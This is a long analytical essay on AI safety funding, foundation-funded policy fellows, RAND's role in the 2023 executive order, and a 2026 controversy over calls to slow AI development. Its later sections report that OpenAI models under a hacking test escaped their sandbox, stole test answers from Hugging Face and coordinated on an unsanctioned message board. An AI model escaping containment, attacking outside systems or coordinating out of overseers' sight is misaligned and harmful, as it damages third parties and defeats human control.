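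The new donors would reduce Coefficient's dominance while giving more of the field a stake in the companies it studies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as coming to depend on frontier AI valuations. Some of that dependence predates the new donors. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, although he and his wife had moved it into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI, and raises the possibility of the labs losing 80% of their value. In that case, the founders' pledges would shrink to about $22 billion, and other safety donors might lose money at the same time.

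Influence over the evaluators is a more serious worry than a crash. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff could capture the groups that oversee it without anyone intending to. "Moloch" is rationalist slang for a bad outcome that nobody wanted but everyone's incentives produced. Employees with similar jobs, friends and advisers would tend to fund evaluations and alignment research, and would rarely fund campaigns to stop their company. By the essay's standard, a group is captured if it has lost the capacity to publish findings that threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings yet. Similarly, a drug research institute that depends on a manufacturer may be honest about a good drug, but patients need to know that it could condemn a bad one.

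The essay predicts that if the worry is justified, within five years Anthropic shares will provide over 40% of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the rest. Its author will concede if non-industry sources provide more than half of the funding and nonprofits' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic. Slower growth would be hard to interpret, since donors may avoid a campaign group simply because they think it is ineffective. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US already accuses Coefficient of refusing her organisation money to serve Anthropic's interests. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Asterisk quotes his guess that well under half of the new money will follow existing grant-makers' advice.

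An employee's own sense of impartiality doesn't show whether money influences their decisions. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about moving from the funder to the lab, an Anthropic employee wrote that owning shares in the company did not affect their decisions much. That may be true, but most people with a conflict of interest would say the same. Rules about accepting money are easier to check. Transformer reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large labs. CAIS, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees in March 2026.

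The new money could also overwhelm the few AI policy groups in Washington. Anton Leicht warns in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy organisations there have the reputation and contacts to use it, and that most of them follow the same strategy. Donors who disagree with that strategy would have to fund it anyway or keep their money. Leicht's example is the compromise bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, which divided advocates in the summer of 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan that ended with a vigil for dead children and did not mention what the bill would do for safety. Leicht fears that other politicians will conclude that proposing a compromise is dangerous.

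Leicht liked the bill and admits he is biased, but he thinks the groups made a reasonable bet, since a better deal might come later. He objects to the whole movement depending on one bet, and warns that putting far more money behind it could provoke a backlash. More donors would not solve this by themselves. If a thousand newly rich employees all give to the same few organisations, the field's strategy will stay the same. Leicht wants donors to build new groups, including some that can work with politicians whom the present coalition puts off.

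## The 2023 dispute over foundation-funded advisers in Washington

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, became a political issue in Washington in October 2023, when Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that it was paying for AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In December he reported that RAND, a large research organisation that the foundation had also funded, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics concluded that a billionaire's fortune was shaping federal policy through a few well-placed experts.

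Lazzaro (2023), summarising the October report in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" by funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. "Covertly" is hard to justify, because Open Philanthropy had publicly invited applications in 2021 and its grants database lists all 15 members of the 2022 cohort with their hosts. Five worked in government: in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Health and Human Services. The other ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and several of the 15 worked on pandemics rather than AI. The cohort cost $2.87 million, or about $191,000 per fellow including training.

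Open Philanthropy then handed the programme to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was the subject of the October report. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had run the programme from the start.

### How a fellow reaches an office

Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. The fellows then approach offices that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Each office decides whom to accept. Horizon pays the salary, which was $105,000 for most fellows in 2023, so the office gets a full-time expert for free. The host fully supervises and directs the work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

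Zwetsloot answered the criticism in an interview for the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon takes no policy positions, that its relationship with Open Philanthropy had always been "really hands-off", and that it refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He argued that government needs its own experts because society can't rely on companies alone to govern AI. One fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others were working on subjects as different as biotechnology research in Russia and checking AI tools for fairness.

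These rules would stop a donor from giving fellows orders, but a donor can also have influence through the choice of fellows. The 2021 call was aimed at people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and applicants were asked for a statement of motivation. Fellows also needed Open Philanthropy's agreement to stay for a second term. Horizon has since said that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Still, a donor who thinks Washington neglects catastrophic risks can expect that supplying AI and biosecurity experts will help, even if no one tells them what to think.

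Horizon's dependence on this donor is hard to measure. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was. If all $14 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be 86%.

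Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. He said the AI industry was putting its own people in Congress, where they might write the laws for their field, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. House ethics guidance bars fellows with outside pay from duties that benefit their sponsor, and federal conflict-of-interest law covers people whom nonprofits lend to executive agencies. But such rules work best against financial gain and are poorly suited to a sponsor that wants to spread an idea. Although Moskovitz owned shares in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy was not an AI company, and its more obvious interest was in persuading the government to take catastrophic risks seriously.

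### Older fellowships and corporate money

Outside organizations have paid for congressional advisers for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies pay most of its congressional fellows. Those societies have views on policy, especially research budgets. Congressional offices want the help. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows, and in 2020 TechCongress, a newer programme for technologists, received seven offers for each of its fellows.

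Companies with a direct stake in AI policy have also funded advisers. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described an earlier case at the White House science office, where Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid some of the staff while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Critics who object to Horizon because of financial conflicts should object more strongly to these arrangements.

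Horizon differs from the traditional AAAS model mainly in how much it depends on one donor with a definite view of AI. But the programmes are not entirely separate, because Horizon has given $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

None of this shows whether fellows change what their offices do. Because some offices wanted a fellow and didn't get one, a researcher could compare them with offices that did. If fellows have influence, the two groups should later introduce different bills or ask different questions at hearings. But fellows choose among their offers and may prefer offices that already agree with them, so the researcher would also have to compare what the offices were doing before the fellows arrived.

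### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend it. He used the April gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that it had been impressed with his earlier work, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. That work included founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot and Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, had also worked at CSET. RAND hosted Horizon fellows as well.

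Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of the order, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be true, since a written draft can be an initial recommendation. How much of RAND's text survived matters more, but the White House didn't publish its drafts.

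In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded the details in a letter to Matheny. Cruz said that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress, and that it protected powerful AI companies. He also pointed to Matheny's seat on Horizon's board and described him as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Matheny had stepped down from the trust in December 2023. Such ties deserved attention, but other parts of the letter were wrong or exaggerated. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it was not, and presented section 4 largely as a plan to control speech.

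The six recommendations come from *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony that RAND's Jeff Alstott gave in September 2023. Biden signed the order only six weeks later, so the White House had probably already written much of it by the time Alstott testified. The recommendations could match the order because the White House followed RAND, or because RAND was recommending what it already expected the White House to do. Matheny's testimony from earlier in the year is more useful for telling which.

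### Tracing the 10²⁶ threshold

The order's best-known safety provision required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) and to report their security measures and safety test results. According to Lawfare, Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence.

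The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. If an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 of them would need about three months to reach it. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $140 million. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only big companies could afford to trigger this provision, so it fits badly with Cruz's theory that the order protected them from competition.

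Matheny proposed something similar three times in 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (8 March), he asked senators to consider tracking where advanced computing hardware goes and what people use it for, but gave no threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence* (19 April), he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, trained models and training runs above 10²⁷ "bit operations". In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (22 June), he gave the House Science Committee a figure of 10²⁶ operations, which later appeared in the order.

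The drop from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ may be only a change of units. If a calculation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit operations, 10²⁷ bit operations equal about 1.25 × 10²⁶ ordinary operations. With 16-bit numbers, they equal about 6 × 10²⁵.

Matheny therefore recommended the legal method six months before the order and the exact number four months before it. Others wanted similar rules too. Sam Altman had asked the Senate in May to license the most capable models. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release and share information about risks. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that month by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and think tanks, used 10²⁶ as an example threshold. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded, so the paper was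 not fully independent support for the number.

The answer to whether the provision would have existed without RAND depends on which part of it one means:

| Part of the provision | Who else supported it before the order | Likely without RAND? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some duty to report on the most capable models | Companies had promised to share similar information voluntarily | Probably |
| Computing power as the trigger | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Probably |
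| The Defense Production Act as the legal basis | No equally clear public proposal | Uncertain |
| The number 10²⁶ | *Frontier AI Regulation*, two weeks after Matheny | Perhaps, but another number was quite possible |

A duty to report was likely because the White House already had voluntary promises from the companies and wanted something firmer. Congress was not going to pass a law soon, so officials needed an existing one, and government lawyers could have found the Defense Production Act without RAND's help. Computing power was an obvious trigger for the duty, since a company can estimate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, also uses computing power, with a threshold ten times lower.

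The rule would have covered models like GPT-4 immediately if the threshold had been 10²⁵, but at 10²⁶ it applied mainly to models that companies had not yet built.

The White House did not adopt everything Matheny asked for. He wanted companies to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. The order instead set the reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the maximum capacity of 100,000 H100s and about 100 times higher than he had proposed. Either officials rejected RAND's figure or RAND revised it.

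On this evidence, RAND probably influenced the wording and perhaps the 10²⁶ figure, but probably not the government's decision to require reports. Dated drafts with named authors could change this estimate. For instance, it would look too low if the 10²⁶ figure first appeared in a RAND draft and officials had not proposed a reporting requirement before then.

Open Philanthropy's influence is even harder to isolate. Matheny had raised the idea in March, before either gift, so the money was not the reason he held that opinion. It may have paid for people to develop the idea, but White House officials already knew Matheny, who had worked there before he joined RAND, and might have asked for his advice anyway. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is generally critical of the network but cautions that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties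 to CSET do not prove that the center's donors dictated their opinions.

Matheny made his case in public hearings, which counts in RAND's favour. But in his April and June statements he mentioned RAND's government research centres and not Open Philanthropy. RAND's policy requires it to disclose who funds its published research, and according to a footnote in the testimony, testimony is not a research publication. The omission may therefore satisfy RAND's rules, but legislators would reasonably have wanted to know about a $5.5 million gift for work on the subject they were discussing.

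### The House Science Committee's letter

In November 2023 the government announced a new AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Press reports named RAND as a likely research partner. In December, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST with several subcommittee leaders. They raised concerns about how the agency would choose whom to fund.

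The lawmakers were concerned that NIST had not publicly explained how outside groups could compete for its research money. They also criticised the field itself, writing that AI safety researchers often cited one another, did not revise their work in response to outside experts, and disagreed about basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold this research to the same scientific standards as any other.

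The procedural complaint is the stronger argument about legitimacy. It is based on the standard that public money should be awarded through open competition, and anyone can check whether NIST met that standard without judging RAND's research or Moskovitz's beliefs. The scientific criticism was fair of some forum research, but RAND has its own review process, so the lawmakers would have needed to assess the specific work NIST planned to fund.

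The signers were not trying to block the institute. Three of them, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren, joined a request two months later for another $10 million to establish it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Tech Policy Press reported that the committee later considered a bill to create a federal centre that would evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, among other tasks.

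### What lasted

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had begun collecting reports and had proposed a permanent rule, but had not finished it. But California and New York both used the order's 10²⁶ threshold in their 2025 laws on frontier AI, after campaigns by safety groups such as Encode, so some of the same advocates helped preserve it.

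In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models. In May 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed. The White House was considering having several agencies review AI models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called this arguably more intrusive than Biden's requirement to share test results.

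This reversal gives some evidence of what would have happened without the 2023 network. Officials who rejected Biden's order and had no wish to please Open Philanthropy moved towards government testing once models became more capable, so much of the pressure for oversight probably came from the technology itself. But the comparison is imperfect because these officials inherited a working institute and several years of debate about how to test models. The network may have made their policy easier to carry out without causing them to want it.

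Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND, with another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

The fellowships have grown despite the change of government. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting its 2027 cohort, with a base salary of $130,000 for most fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior level. It had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and had started a separate programme to place experienced people in executive branch offices quickly. Over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. The fellowships have continued since the end of the order that made the network controversial, but officials of the new administration now direct the work of those placed under them.

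## An investigation that traced personal ties behind the 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student newspaper at Stanford University, accused effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Its article connects five events between July and September: a security breach, an open letter, a technical report, a resignation and a chief executive's essay. Most of its evidence concerns the careers, donations and private lives of the people involved. The personal ties it describes are mostly real. There is good evidence that people planned the publicity around the resignation, but almost none that anyone planned the five events together.

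### From the breach to Amodei's essay

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They escaped and took the test answers from Hugging Face's systems.

A week later, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. The signers want the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They include Amodei, four of his co-founders at Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers don't all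 agree, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One Google employee, Danny Sawyer, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

The technical report came out on 26 August. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had traded messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

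Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and at most a few months at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). The thread drew more than 170 million views. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

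Four days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and called for AI companies in democracies, and then governments worldwide, to coordinate on pacing. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

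### The Stanford Review's evidence

The Stanford Review argues that a network of EA-linked nonprofits, donors and researchers "instrumentalized" the breach, the letter and the resignation. It uses several kinds of evidence:

- Accounts on the EA Forum, such as those of METR's founder Beth Barnes and Redwood's founder Buck Shlegeris.
- Past jobs. Page Hedley of Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that helped to organise the letter, used to work at Longview Philanthropy.
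- Grants, including the money that METR's and Redwood's circle receives from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Political donations, both by individuals and by Anthropic to members of Congress who introduced AI bills.
- Marriages, past relationships and shared homes. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR and who once lived with Amodei. Shlegeris used to date Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her role in the collapse of FTX.
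- Timing. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon posted the thread, and well-known safety advocates reposted the thread within 15 minutes.

The article acknowledges that a slowdown might reduce existential risk, but it suggests that AI safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", which it doesn't identify.

Much of this was already public. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) had described the early reposts on 10 September and a $20,000 scholarship that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation reportedly gave Coxon in 2022. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also talked about the 18 minutes on the *All-In* podcast. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks, says he claimed only that Coxon's message reached the public through an existing advocacy network, and that claim seems clearly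 true.

The ties in the article are poor evidence of influence, because people with such ties could have reached the same view independently. Sacks, for example, edited the Stanford Review as a student, and the article's method would count this as evidence that the White House was behind the article. But conservative Stanford students could easily distrust effective altruists without help from Sacks.

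### Checking the facts

The article says that 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July and that the letter called on the government to slow AI development. A copy of the list that a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. The wrong number hardly matters, but misstating the request does, because the letter asks for the ability to slow down later. Mowshowitz, a supporter, praised this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as clever drafting, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come.

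Some of the claimed ties are wrong or misleading:

- The article says that Jaan Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn finances the fund and was one of the institute's five founders, but two of the others, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have run the institute.
- It calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is known for progress studies, which tries to understand and speed up technological progress, and has written about how that movement differs from effective altruism. The article uses Crawford to connect Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to EA.
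- It mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley joined Longview in 2024.
- It links Adler to Anthropic through a political action committee to which Adler donated and which gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic. Adler gave money to this committee and did not receive any from Anthropic.

The article also leaves out that Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI. That history is a more obvious reason for them to help lab employees write a letter than anything on the EA Forum.

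The article's treatment of Congress has a similar gap. Representative Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so the bill existed in some form before the disclosure. Anthropic may be his campaign's largest donor, as the article says, but in October the company was circulating a weaker bill of its own.

Even so, the investigation's central observation is correct. METR and Redwood have strong, long-standing ties to effective altruism, as do many of their staff and funders. Most of the evidence for this was already available in public profiles and grant databases.

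### How surprising are the ties?

Suppose that an investigator looks into five people behind a report and finds that all five have an EA tie. How much this shows depends on how common such ties are among people who do that kind of work. If 60% of them have a tie, or if 90% do (both numbers are invented), the chance of getting five out of five without any plan is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08 \qquad 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

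So the same finding would be fairly surprising in the first case and more likely than not in the second.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a secret plan is 20% likely, and that any such plan would certainly involve only people with EA ties. After learning about the five, they should raise their estimate of a secret plan's likelihood to about 76% if the base rate is 60%, but only to about 30% if it is 90%.

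Both calculations assume that the five people were drawn independently and at random from the whole field. Colleagues aren't independent, since they recruit friends and former co-workers, and some marry each other. In an extreme case, everybody at 60% of organisations has an EA tie and nobody at the other 40% does. Five people from a single organisation would then all have ties 60% of the time, instead of 8%. If they came from two organisations, it would happen 36% of the time. People from METR and Redwood wrote the August report, and the Redwood author was working for METR under contract.

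The base rate also rises with every new kind of tie that counts. If an uninvolved person has a 20% chance of having each of eight unrelated kinds of tie, the chance of having at least one is about 83% (1 − 0.8⁸). The Stanford Review counts forum accounts, former employers, employers' donors, spouses, ex-partners and former housemates, which makes it hard for anyone who works on AI safety in Berkeley to have no ties. Forum activity is an especially weak sign. For example, the EA Forum's staff copied Cotra's essay about being surprised by the breach from the blog Planned Obsolescence, with permission.

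Nobody has measured what share of AI evaluators have ties to effective altruism (EA), though I would guess it is closer to 90% than to 60% at places like METR and Redwood. The letter's signers would be a better group to check for a surprising number of ties, because they come from several large companies, where EA ties should be much less common. A researcher could check a random sample of the 867 who had given their names by the first evening. The Stanford Review instead looked into the organisers, who are the most likely to have such ties whether or not there was a plan.

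### A planned media launch

The evidence of coordination is much stronger for Coxon's resignation. The Journal's story appeared at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time and the thread at 8:04, so Coxon must have talked to the newspaper beforehand. The first three people to repost the thread were Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers, so all three are unlikely to have found the thread by chance.

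The Stanford Review's article omits the best evidence, although it had been public for a month. In late September, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. Pirate Wires had obtained an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book an interview for Coxon, and two people with direct knowledge confirmed the arrangement. The same day as the email, Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on the whistleblowing and going public, and he answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that the firm had also booked interviews for MIRI's Nate Soares to coincide with Coxon's publicity.

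Coxon's fuller account, in the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, is that he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. He told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but that no organisation had helped promote it before it went up. An email from the day after the post doesn't contradict that, but it makes "Not at all" very hard to defend as an answer to what Fox News asked.

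People who present themselves as speaking alone should say if professionals are helping them, especially when asked on television, and a critic can point out that Coxon appears not to have done so. That complaint is about Coxon's candour and doesn't make the warning false. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that Pirate Wires did not dispute what Coxon said about AI. The firm's client list is also a bad guide to anyone's ideology, since it has included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who blames effective altruism for much of what is wrong with AI.

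In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon is sincere but describes him as a long-time believer who joined the labs to change them from within, as EA career advisers recommend. The profile only partly fits this description. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with rationalists in London. But he then spent three years making models more capable, and a friend who argued that this work was dangerous could not talk him out of it. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

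A newspaper interview, a group chat and a publicist are enough to explain everything about the launch. The plan could have involved fewer than 20 people and begun days before the post. Amodei, OpenAI and the researchers behind the METR report did not need to be involved. Encode is the main overlap with the earlier events, since it helped to organise the July letter and its general counsel was among the first to repost Coxon. That is a reason to look further, but a group that campaigns for AI regulation would want to support the letter and Coxon's post anyway.

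### One breach, many alarmed people

A simpler connection between the five events is that OpenAI's models did break into another company. OpenAI confirmed the main facts itself, in July and again in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the METR report. It had also announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood were investigating and would publish their findings. The authors' ties to effective altruism might affect how they interpreted the agents' behaviour, but they can't explain why OpenAI, which had good reason to play the incident down, gave the same basic account.

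Altman's reaction came before the METR report or Coxon's resignation. He said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July. Soon afterwards, he said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development. Altman is unlikely to have been acting for the EA network, because OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode less than a year earlier. OpenAI nonetheless endorsed the letter Encode had helped organise.

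Mowshowitz describes what followed as a preference cascade. Many people hold an opinion but keep quiet because they think they are alone or fear for their jobs. When a few speak up, others find it easier to follow, and a view that seemed rare can look common within days. Coxon's description fits this. He rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he revealed no secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. Others left around the same time. Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, and Mowshowitz quotes a Google engineer, Robert O'Callahan, who resigned because his team's chips would make AI progress even faster.

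Mowshowitz also answers the charge that the companies stirred up fear as marketing or to capture regulation. He says the companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if they were running such a campaign. This argument is weaker against the Stanford Review, which mostly accuses nonprofits and donors. A company might also prefer that its chief executive, rather than its staff, speak on the subject.

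The public was already turning against AI for other reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that data centres, electricity bills and fear for jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that this anger had "collided" with the safety researchers' alarm. She had not been sure this would happen, because the left distrusted safety researchers and the more technocratic researchers were reluctant to join a mass movement.

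Close timing is also weaker evidence of coordination when many statements come out in the same summer. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists several rival statements from late July. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rallied companies behind open models on 24 July. Mark Zuckerberg published a case for giving everyone access to superintelligence on 28 July, the same day as *Pacing the Frontier*, but nobody thinks he coordinated with Encode.

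The letter's timing is another problem for the accusation. The letter came out only a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it had more than 1,100 signers from competing companies on its first day, and its text doesn't mention the breach. Its organisers had probably started work before the disclosure. If so, they planned the letter in advance, but not to exploit a breach they didn't yet know about.

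The rival explanation allows for active advocates, who had organisations, publicists and media contacts ready and used them when the breach gave them an opening. Their work may well have made a difference. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of September as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. It is hard to say how much of that rise was due to Coxon, to the publicity around the thread, or to Amodei and the other chief executives. Amodei's essay links to both the letter and the METR report, so they probably influenced him, but people normally publish reports hoping that others will act on them. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks before the essay, which makes it less likely that everything depended on Coxon.

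A single plan would also have required people who were at odds to work together. In September, Soares and Amodei both wanted slower progress, but Soares, whose interviews the publicists timed to match Coxon's, signed the November statement against Anthropic. It is hard to see the two men as partners in a scheme to increase one network's influence.

Dated private documents could settle most of this. The most useful would be early drafts of *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay, a record of who saw them, and the publicists' contract with Coxon, showing who paid. If the contract began on 9 September and Coxon or a friend paid for it, his account would look mostly right. If Encode or a large donor had hired the firm in August, the launch would look like an organisation's campaign. Supporting the Stanford Review's larger claim would require messages from before 8 September in which the letter's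 organisers, the METR investigators, Coxon and Amodei's staff agreed on what each would publish and when. Even Amuse on X, which is convinced that the funding matters, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing any post.

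## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, and who shaped its AI policy

The Stanford Review published its investigation in late October 2026, but Trump administration officials had been blaming effective altruism for the calls to slow AI development since mid-September. They described the movement as a hidden power behind AI policy. One check on that description is who persuaded the president to weaken or drop two measures the White House considered in 2026.

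### The posts and the memo

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax". The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

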